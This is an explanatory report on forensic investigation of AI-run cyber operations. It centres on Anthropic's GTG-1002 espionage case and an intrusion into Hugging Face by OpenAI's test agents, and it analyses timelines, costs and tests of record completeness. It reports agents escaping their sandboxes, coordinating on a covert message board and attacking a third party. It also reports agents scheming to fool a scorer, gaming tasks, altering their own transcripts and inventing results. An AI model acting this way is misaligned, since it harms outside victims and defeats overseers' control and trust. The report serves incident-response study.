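# Investigating AI-run cyber operations after the fact: methods, time and cost

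## What an AI-run cyber operation is and what records it leaves

An AI-run cyber operation is an attempted or successful intrusion in which AI agents choose and carry out most of the steps. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, picking an action, running it through a software tool and reading the result before picking the next action. The agents may attack with or without a person's instruction. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a spying campaign that it believed was the first documented cyberattack carried out largely by AI. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

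Investigating such an operation after the fact means working out from stored records what the agents did and why. Records are usually plentiful because the software around an agent stores nearly everything the agent does, and much of the difficulty is their volume. Hundreds of agents can work at once, day and night, and most of what they try achieves nothing. OpenAI's agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about three days, and the fullest accounts of what they did there came out more than six weeks later.

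### A transcript entry and the matching log line

The fullest record is the transcript, the stored record of one agent's run. It contains the agent's instructions, the reasoning the model wrote out before acting (its chain of thought), its actions and the results it saw. A tool call is one action taken through software, such as running a command or fetching a page. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents notes that a transcript is also called a "trace" or "trajectory". The computers an agent interacts with also keep system logs, which record what happened on them independently of the agent.

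In an invented case, an agent must break a practice program and report a code word hidden inside it. The agent gets stuck and tries another company's file server.

| | Transcript entry | Line in the file server's log |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Break program 41 and report the code word | none |
| Chain of thought | "Program 41 looks unbreakable. Someone may have posted the answer. Try the file server." | none |
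| Tool call | Fetch the page `/answers` from the file server | `GET /answers` |
| Result | Access refused | `403` (the code for a refused request) |
| Time | Run began at about 13:00 | `14:07:31 UTC` |
| Identity | Run 2218 of a named model | `203.0.113.9` (a network address) |

The server's owner can learn from the log line alone only that someone requested a page at a certain second and did not get it. The request could have come from a search engine's crawler or a thief. The transcript shows the purpose of the request and links it to what the same agent did before and afterwards.

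Transcripts are less precise about timing. Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face case on OpenAI's premises. The transcripts they received had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

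They are also weaker evidence of what the agent's actions achieved. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, when the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent's report of success therefore needs to be checked against the system concerned. In the Hugging Face case, a few agents also altered small parts of their own transcripts.

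Transcripts can also be very long. Developers measure text in tokens, the units in which models read and write, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. A transcript of four million tokens contains about three million words, roughly the length of thirty novels.

### Who holds which record

If the agents ran on a developer's service, the developer has the transcripts and account data showing who registered, who paid and when the sessions took place. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a paper from August 2025, sorts what an investigator needs into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper adds that developers and the companies that deploy agents may hold chains of thought and system details that nobody else can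 see. With these records, a developer can establish what the agents had been told and which actions belong together. The developer cannot see what happened on a victim's machine beyond what came back to the agent, or any work the attacker gave to another company's model.

Account data can also mislead. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes criminals who collect other people's access keys for AI services in bulk, probably so that later attacks will appear under the owners' names.

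The victim's system logs can show which machines and accounts an intruder reached, when, and often which files it opened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows what a victim can and cannot work out from its own evidence. The company could explain how the intruder had got in and which parts of its systems it had reached, and it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It concluded that agents were at work from the pattern of many thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived machines. It could not tell which model the agents ran on. It considered a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anybody can download and run. Both guesses assumed an outside attacker. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When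 the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts.

Third parties hold fragments of the record, which can be very important. Hugging Face later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions, quoted at length in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face rebuilt the actions by matching logs from its own platform with logs retrieved from a rented machine that belonged to neither company, which the agents had taken over as a launching point. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 items that the agents had left in public repositories. Such fragments can confirm a step or fill a gap in the sequence, but their holders cannot tell how much is missing.

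Transcripts are sometimes also stored outside the developer's systems. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, explained in August 2026 that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave logs of users' prompts on the machine where they run. One attacker copied such agents onto a server he had hijacked. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the server's owner downloaded the attacker's entire working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS. They recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning. The sessions documented breaches of at least 14 companies and contained his résumé, which he had asked Claude to edit. The researchers could not determine from the logs whether he ever made any money.

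Check Point Research describes a similar find from a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies, where one operator's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Every operation in that digest had come to light through attackers' mistakes or developers' monitoring, not victims' own defences. Hugging Face, whose own monitoring raised the alarm in July, has since been an exception. Still, the known cases are heavily skewed towards those in which somebody happened to obtain a transcript. If a careful attacker runs an open-weight model on private machines, no developer has anything to hand over, and investigators would have to work from logs and fragments.

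A few matching details can show that two organizations hold records of the same incident. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 describes an example from 20 July. While looking into an alert on their own network, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Until then, the two companies had been treating what they found as separate incidents.

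### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The operators targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical tasks and assigned them to groups of agents. They told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

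Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before the agents moved from scouting to attack. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, which a developer can observe on its own service. The estimate covers only running the operation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework, which people did, had been the hardest part.

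Anthropic's investigation took ten days. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its analysts relied heavily on Claude to work through the data. During the operation, Claude had often overstated its findings to the attackers and had sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported. Investigators who read such transcripts have to do the same, and they need the victims' systems to do it. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the group's use of Claude, not anything the group did with other models.

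Critics said the report lacked technical evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that these traces let other defenders look for the same attack on their own systems, and that good incident reports usually include them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for going public but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Easterly wrote that without them, outsiders could not tell how often people had intervened or where the model had hallucinated. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had preferred not to release them publicly.

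That reply addresses Beaumont's complaint only for organisations inside those agreements. It doesn't address Easterly's, because the details Easterly asked for are in the transcripts, which Anthropic did not publish. Six months later, Check Point Research noted that independent researchers had disputed the disclosure because it lacked indicators. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists the campaign, but its entry draws on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

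The attribution to China is equally hard to check from outside. Anthropic stated it with "high confidence". Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Usage logs added some circumstantial support, because the operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would choose a closely watched American model when it could have used a private one.

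### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The second case began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sealed-off virtual computer, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

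OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some that got stuck found they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on it between 8 and 13 July, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything. They did not trust this shortcut, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the calculated flags would have passed. The agents then spent much of their effort on the board looking for a way to fool the scorer they expected, and searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might show how it worked. About 700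 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 recovered actions failed. It also quotes Hugging Face as saying that agents bring a "step increase" in the evidence defenders must interpret. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and one of them wrote in its chain of thought that it was "clearly unethical".

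### What investigators ask

GTG-1002 was deliberate misuse, in which people used agents to carry out intrusions. An investigator of such a case tries to identify those people and determine how closely they steered the agents. Prompts and account data are the most important evidence, and the operators will not help. They are the developer's customers, so the developer can cut off their access, but it cannot question them.

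In the Hugging Face incident, the agents exceeded their task, so there was no human plan to uncover. According to The Decoder, METR argues that the central questions in such cases are what motivated the agents and how training and circumstances produced those motives. Here the developer is also the operator, so it has the transcripts, the instructions and the staff who set up the test. But its own precautions failed, and outsiders see only what it agrees to show them. Wijk and colleagues could request data from OpenAI but could not take it directly from the company's systems.

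An investigator may not know at first which kind of case it is. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it knew that the agents came from a test. Some cases are also mixed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, notes that a trusted tool can do damage when an outsider hides instructions in text an agent reads, and that an agent may faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a legitimate user.

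Investigators of an AI-run operation usually ask what was done, which agents did it, what effect it had, why it was done, and whether it is over. Transcripts and system logs together can establish what was done. It is harder to tell which agent took which action when hundreds of copies of one model are at work, some on identical tasks and under names they made up. Evidence of the effect comes mostly from the victim's logs.

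Access to chains of thought makes the most difference when investigators are trying to work out why agents acted as they did. Hugging Face, which didn't have the agents' chains of thought, inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that learning about the scorer had mattered more, since many agents were already convinced that their task had no solution.

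The hardest thing to establish can be whether an operation is over, because stopping the agents does not remove what they left behind. Early in July OpenAI rebuilt its package store after a compromise, and the rebuild wiped an earlier message board. OpenAI let the tests resume on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents from a separate run, on a different model, found access material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator rights. Most of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face had stopped running a week before.

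## Measuring how much longer the investigation takes

The ratio of investigation time to operation time depends on when counting starts and stops, and on whether time is measured in calendar days or working time. For the Hugging Face case, defensible ratios range from 1.3 to more than 17.

The calendar time covers six stages. Detection lasts until somebody notices the intrusion, and attribution lasts until investigators know whose agents were responsible. Access is the wait for transcripts and logs. During analysis, investigators read these records and work out what happened, and during checking they test whether the findings hold. During review, before publication, the company that owns the records reads drafts and asks for corrections or removals. These stages often overlap, so the sum of their lengths can exceed the total time.

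### The calendar of the Hugging Face case

Hugging Face's forensic reconstruction, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or about 4.5 days. The company put the agents' time inside its own infrastructure at roughly two and a half days. Before that, the agents were scouting and preparing their launching point on the rented machine.

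The work was also very uneven. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives a total of 17,613 recovered actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them to 11 July alone, which is about one every eleven seconds.

The dates below come from Hugging Face, OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues. The last column counts days from the final recovered action.

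| Date (2026) | Event | Days from end of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An OpenAI agent in training, stuck on an impossible task, tries to break into the package store and fails | 66 before |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents in the store | 62 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store; around this time an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 48 before |
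| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 16 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the store offline | 8 before |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First recovered action of the attack | 4.5 before |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action; Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access the same day | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 3 after |
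| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 6 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents | 7 after |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline | 14 after |
| 29 July | Wijk and colleagues start work at OpenAI (first visit, to 31 July) | 16 after |
| 5–6 August | Second visit | 23–24 after |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, with a nearly complete set of transcripts | 33–34 after |
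| 26 August | OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues publish their reports | 44 after |

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem before the attack began. The alert on 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to find services that respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator rights over the store. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

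The missed signals had consequences beyond the lost time. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) compiled a chronology from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. According to that chronology, training of a new, "highly persistent" model began on 11 June, when the message board was already about a month old. The model had access to the store and could use what earlier agents had written there. Agents running on this research model later did most of the work in the attack.

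### Ratios

The reports of 26 August came out 44 days after the attack ended, which is 9.8 times the length of the attack. Other measures give very different results.

| Measure | Length | Multiple of the 4.5-day attack |
|---|---|---|
| Days outside investigators spent on OpenAI's premises | 6 days | 1.3 |
| End of attack to OpenAI's link with its own agents | 7 days | 1.6 |
| End of attack to Hugging Face's technical timeline | 14 days | 3.1 |
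| The same on-site days, counted for each of three people | 18 person-days | 4.0 |
| Outside investigation, from first visit to publication | 28 days | 6.2 |
| End of attack to the reports of 26 August | 44 days | 9.8 |

If the attack includes only the two and a half days inside Hugging Face, every multiple is 1.8 times as large, and 44 days is 17.6 times as long as the attack.

Different readers need different figures. The seven days matter to a victim that needs to know who attacked it and whether the attacker will return. Other companies that run similar tests and want to avoid the same failure had to wait the full 44 days for an explanation. Somebody planning an investigation needs to know the labour involved, but the published figure of 18 person-days is incomplete. It leaves out the writing that the outside investigators did at home, and all work by staff at OpenAI, Hugging Face and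 CrowdStrike, the security firm that OpenAI brought in to validate key findings. None of these organisations has published its staff's hours.

The ratio can reverse when it compares labour instead of calendar time. About 1,200 agents used the message board. If each worked for one day, which is probably an underestimate because many ran for several, they put in 1,200 agent-days, compared with the investigators' 18 person-days. The comparison is loose because the investigators also used AI agents, but it helps explain how a short operation can leave years' worth of material to read.

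The measured length depends just as much on the chosen start and end dates. Counting from the alert of 27 June, OpenAI took 23 days to recognise what its agents had done to Hugging Face, and most of those days passed before the attack ended. The end date can also vary, because OpenAI had reported all workloads on the family of research models shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Anthropic's ten-day investigation of GTG-1002 does not include the month or more that passed before it published.

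Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* appeared on 25 September, 30 days after the reports of 26 August and 74 days after the attack. It was written by people outside both companies. Three of them, from the startup Parse, learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While looking into that, they found chains of shortened web links in which agents had stored pieces of attack code. Over the next two weeks they decoded more than 80,000 such pieces, all from links that had been public since July. Hugging Face told them that it already had the same material, although it had not known of this list of links. The report therefore added a great deal to public knowledge but probably less to Hugging Face's. If 25 September is taken as the finish, the investigation took 16 times as long as the attack.

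### Where the 44 days went

OpenAI recognised its own agents after seven of the 44 days. Outside investigators started work nine days later and published 28 days after that.

Hugging Face detected the attack quickly. The agents first extracted internal data from one of its servers early on Saturday 11 July, and the company locked them out on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". OpenAI took eleven and a half days to detect the agents, which reached the internet through the rebuilt package store just after midnight UTC on 8 July and were exposed by an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Activity on OpenAI's own network set off that alert, almost six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

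Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents took full control of a machine on OpenAI's network and created an administrator account. OpenAI believes the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in hindsight, when it already knew the signs of the incident well.

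Attribution came a week after the attack ended and depended more on contact between the companies than on analysis. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, an exchange about stolen credentials revealed that both companies were dealing with the same incident. Hugging Face might have saved several days by following up sooner on the OpenAI server name in its own evidence, though neither company has explained when Hugging Face found the name or how its staff interpreted it.

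Getting access to the data caused the next delay. Wijk and colleagues reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and began that evening with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI supplied about 200 more during the visit, and the full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. On the night of 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data that would let them confirm they had seen all the relevant activity. They were also willing to proceed with what they had, provided their report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the complete records would have taken substantially longer.

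That choice saved less time than expected. In their second full draft, the investigators warned that they probably had only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample, collected more transcripts and invited them back. The nearly complete set was ready for the visit of 15 August, 17 days after the investigation had begun. All the graphs and most of the analysis in the published report come from that set. The investigators did this analysis in the last two of their six days on site, using methods they had developed during the earlier visits.

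Checking and review are hard to separate in this case. OpenAI received a draft on the night of 7 August and replied on 12 August with comments and redactions, which were review. It also redid the investigators' estimate of how complete the transcripts were, and this check changed the course of the investigation. After the final visit, the work was closer to pure review. The investigators submitted their report on 19 August, and it went back and forth for most of the week before publication.

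### Reading time for people and for models

AI saves the most time on reading. OpenAI withheld some figures about the size of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, so the calculation below assumes an average of 3 million tokens per transcript. It also assumes three quarters of a word per token, a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year.

- 1,300 transcripts × 3 million tokens = 3.9 billion tokens
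- 3.9 billion tokens × 0.75 = about 2.9 billion words
- 2.9 billion words ÷ 250 words a minute = about 11.7 million minutes, or 195,000 hours
- 195,000 hours ÷ 2,000 hours a year = about 97 years

Three investigators splitting the material would each need more than 32 years to read it all once, without taking notes or going back to compare passages.

The time a model needs depends mainly on the rate limit, the number of tokens a minute that the provider lets a customer process. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit twice. The table applies each limit to the full 3.9 billion tokens, although the investigators had the full set only on their third visit. The last column is for twelve passes, because they ran twelve classifier sweeps. In a classifier sweep, a model reads every part of the transcripts and marks one specified kind of behaviour.

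| Visit | Rate limit (tokens a minute) | One pass | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 million | 98 minutes | 19.5 hours |
| Second | 180 million | 22 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Third | 400 million | 10 minutes | 2 hours |

These are minimum times. They assume that the investigators used the whole limit without interruption, and they exclude time spent writing instructions, repeating failed requests or waiting for the model to write its answers. The average transcript length is also uncertain, but the gap between human and machine is so wide that this hardly affects the conclusion. At 1 million tokens per transcript, one person would need 32 years and a model at the highest limit would need a little over three minutes. At 10 million, the person would need 325 years and the model 33 minutes.

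The higher limits still made a practical difference, because twelve passes in two hours left the investigators time to correct mistakes, such as a badly worded instruction, and run the sweep again. On a two-day visit, 19.5 hours of machine reading would have left little time for that.

But the investigators' reading time then became the bottleneck, so raising the rate limit again would only have given them more to read. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of findings. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages take one person about 33 hours to read, or three people eleven hours each if they split the pages. A model would need only two hours to go through all the transcripts twelve times. The investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve final sweeps, which covered large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security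 checks.

### The limit on faster analysis

The outside investigation ran for 28 days, from 29 July to 26 August, and the investigators spent six of them on OpenAI's premises. If doing that analysis instantly had saved all six days, the investigation would have taken 22 days, about a fifth less, and the wait from the end of the attack to the reports would have dropped from 44 days to 38. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took, a limit programmers call Amdahl's law.

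The timeline that Wijk and colleagues published shows how the other 22 days were spent. The investigators spent about nine days writing and revising, and about nine waiting for OpenAI's comments and redactions. They waited two more days for answers about data and further visits, and the last two days passed between OpenAI's final edits and publication. These figures are approximate because the timeline mostly gives only the day on which a draft or proposal changed hands. OpenAI was collecting transcripts during part of the waiting time.

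Some of the nine days counted as writing surely went to analysis, which AI could have shortened. Excluding all nine, along with the six days on site, still leaves 13 days.

Earlier access to the records might have saved more than twice as much time as instant analysis. If the nearly complete set had been ready on 29 July, a single visit might have been enough. With the same ten days of writing and review that followed the last visit, the report would have come out on about 10 August, 16 days sooner. This estimate is optimistic because the investigators built many of their tools during the first two visits, and OpenAI was still investigating and did not have the set ready to hand over.

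### Hugging Face's analysis in hours

Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July seems to contradict this. The company ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported that it did "in hours what would usually take days", which let it match the attacker's speed.

The claim is plausible for the task it describes. Hugging Face used the agents to rebuild the timeline, extract traces that would help identify the attacker, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. All of this work was meant to establish what the intruder did on the company's systems. The company already had the log, so it did not need to wait for permission.

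The log was also much shorter than the transcripts at OpenAI. Even at a generous guess of 1,000 tokens per action, its 17,613 actions would come to less than 18 million tokens. The transcripts were more than 200 times as long, again assuming 3 million tokens each. If a trained analyst needed 30 seconds per action, reading the whole log would take 147 hours, or nearly four working days for a team of five, so "days" is a fair description of the work without AI.

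Hugging Face did not publish a start or finish time for the analysis, so outsiders cannot work out how many hours it took. The company first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the attack data, then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. It has not said whether the hours include the time spent trying the commercial models.

Other questions took longer to answer. On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It answered this eleven days later in its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In the passage that Schneier on Security quotes, the company reports that, apart from the five datasets, the agents had read only operational metadata tied to search queries. The number of recorded actions hardly changed between the two publications, which suggests that the company spent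 the extra days establishing what the actions had affected, checking and writing, rather than finding more actions.

The attacker's identity remained unknown until 20 July, when OpenAI supplied the missing evidence. A detailed account of the agents' reasons took until 26 August. Hugging Face could not have produced that account by analysing its log faster, because only OpenAI held the transcripts containing the agents' reasoning.

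## Collecting the records and testing whether they are complete and unaltered

Investigators of an AI-run operation collect records in roughly five steps. They preserve what exists, choose a rule for selecting relevant transcripts, request the data from whoever holds it, estimate how much is missing, and widen the request if too much is missing. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts selected by the first rule held only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack, which the outside investigators discovered only because they tested for missing records. They also had to look for altered records, since even a complete set of transcripts can contain false entries.

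### Preserving records during the response

People responding to an intrusion need to copy the records before they delete accounts, wipe storage or rebuild machines to shut the intruder out, because any of these steps can destroy evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised package store offline on 5 July, it preserved the contents before bringing a replacement online. On 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also preserved files from the agents' outside storage account, which contained the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two companies' cases.

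OpenAI also copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The copy held about 20 million files and folders. Of these, 1.2 million had names starting with "zz", a prefix that agents used to make their messages appear first in a listing. Wijk and colleagues worked with those 1.2 million entries and examined the rest with help from an OpenAI researcher. A random sample suggested that the other entries were mostly by-products of agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks, not messages.

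Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments, because agents cut each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 5,855 files, and 1,366 of the files were incomplete or corrupted.

Wijk and colleagues had far less material from the period before the attack, because rebuilding the store on 6 July had wiped the earlier board from the running system. They saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from the days in between.

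### Two selection rules

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the message board. The company first searched transcripts for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses and internal systems, the rented machine, or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This produced about 80 transcripts at first and about 285 in the end.

For the final visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address and handed over every match. Of the 1,196 matches, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Including the earlier set, which partly overlapped with this one, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts.

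A search for signs of intrusion depends on what investigators already know about the attack, so it can miss agents that used an unknown route. It also tends to leave out agents that saw the board and did not join in. Without those agents, investigators cannot calculate how common a behaviour was. Wijk and colleagues found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. They could not have calculated this from only the agents that showed signs of attacking.

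The search for signs of intrusion did not even find most of the attack. The 285 transcripts were about 22% of the eventual 1,300 and held roughly 30% of the attack activity, so choosing 285 of the 1,300 at random would probably have done almost as well. (In early August, of course, nobody had a list of the 1,300 to choose from.)

The simple rule is also easier for outsiders to check, because it fits in one sentence and anyone with access to the data can rerun it. The earlier rule is harder to reconstruct. The board's address was one of the signs OpenAI searched for, and it alone later matched 1,196 transcripts, so OpenAI must have narrowed the first results in some other way that Wijk and colleagues do not describe.

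But the simple rule also misses any agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the board, and any that ran other tests or was active on other dates. Judging by the rounded totals, about 100 of the earlier 285 transcripts did not match the rule, so the investigators were right to keep both sets.

With the larger set, the investigators corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The word "PHASEONE" appeared often on the board, and they had taken it for a stage of some joint project. It was actually the name of an agent that had organised much of the work on the board and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active.

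### The tracing test

The investigators measured what was missing by comparing the transcripts with the message board. The test has three steps:

1. Draw messages at random from the board, leaving out pieces of files.
2. Search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each message and for the action that posted it.
3. Count the messages that cannot be traced.

The test works because the board and the transcripts separately record the same activity. A message on the board proves that some agent posted it, whether or not the investigators have that agent's transcript. The share of messages they can trace to a transcript is therefore an estimate of how much of the board's activity their transcripts cover, even if they don't know how many transcripts exist.

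On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent try to trace 100 messages to their authors. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent traced only three of those. OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six of the same 15. It then drew a sample of 2,000 messages, narrowed it to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated the true figure at roughly 30%.

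The change from three to six shows that a trace can fail either because the transcript is missing or because the search overlooked it. Overlooked transcripts make the coverage look worse than it is. Mistaken matches have the opposite effect, and they were a real possibility here because agents chose their own names and at least one accidentally posted under another's name. A match to the exact action that posted a message is therefore stronger evidence than a match by name and content.

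On their final visit, the investigators repeated the test with the full set and a new sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July. They told the analysis agent to search exhaustively and to try other methods if its first attempt failed. It traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them and six more only to the agent responsible for them, but it could not trace the remaining message.

### Margins of error

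With samples this small, chance alone could have moved the results a good deal. The intervals below use the Wilson method, a standard way of calculating a range for a proportion. If *x* of *n* messages are traced and *p* = *x*/*n*, the 95% interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For three out of 15, this gives 0.26 ± 0.19, or 7% to 45%.

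| Test | Transcripts searched | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search, attack messages | about 285 | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7–45% |
| OpenAI's closer search, same messages | about 285 | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
| OpenAI's larger sample, attack messages | about 285 | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| Final test, agent found | about 1,300 | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6–99.8% |
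| Final test, exact action found | about 1,300 | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |

The intervals account for chance in sampling but not for errors in the search. Finding six out of 15 was consistent with the set containing most of the attack activity, but OpenAI's larger sample made that very unlikely.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the final test that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. The best estimate, 99%, supports this, but the confidence interval extends slightly below 95%. A sample of 1,000 messages with the same failure rate would have narrowed the interval to between 98.2% and 99.5%.

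The final test is also less informative about the attack than about the board as a whole, because its sample came from messages on every subject. If about 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, as in the first draw, tracing all 15 would give an interval of 80% to 100%. Repeating OpenAI's test of 300 attack messages on the full set would have given a more reliable answer.

### Agents covered and activity covered

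In the final test, the transcripts covered 99% of the agents and 93% of the actions. An agent counts as covered if the investigators have any part of its transcript, but an action counts only if they have the part in which it happened.

Most of the untraced actions happened during periods missing from the transcripts. Three messages appeared on the board after the transcripts of the agents that wrote them had ended, one of them half an hour later and another about three and a half hours later. Two came from a period lost from one agent's transcript when its virtual computer was reset. The rows in Wijk and colleagues' published results table add up to 101, not 100, probably because one message, which a script sent after its agent's transcript had ended, appears in two rows.

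Both percentages are shares of messages, so they don't measure how many agents are missing from the records. Suppose 100 agents post messages and another 100 only read them. Investigators who lack all the readers' transcripts could still trace every message, even though half the agents are missing. The selection rule in the Hugging Face case guarded against this. An agent that only read the board would normally have the board's address in its transcript, so the search would have found that transcript.

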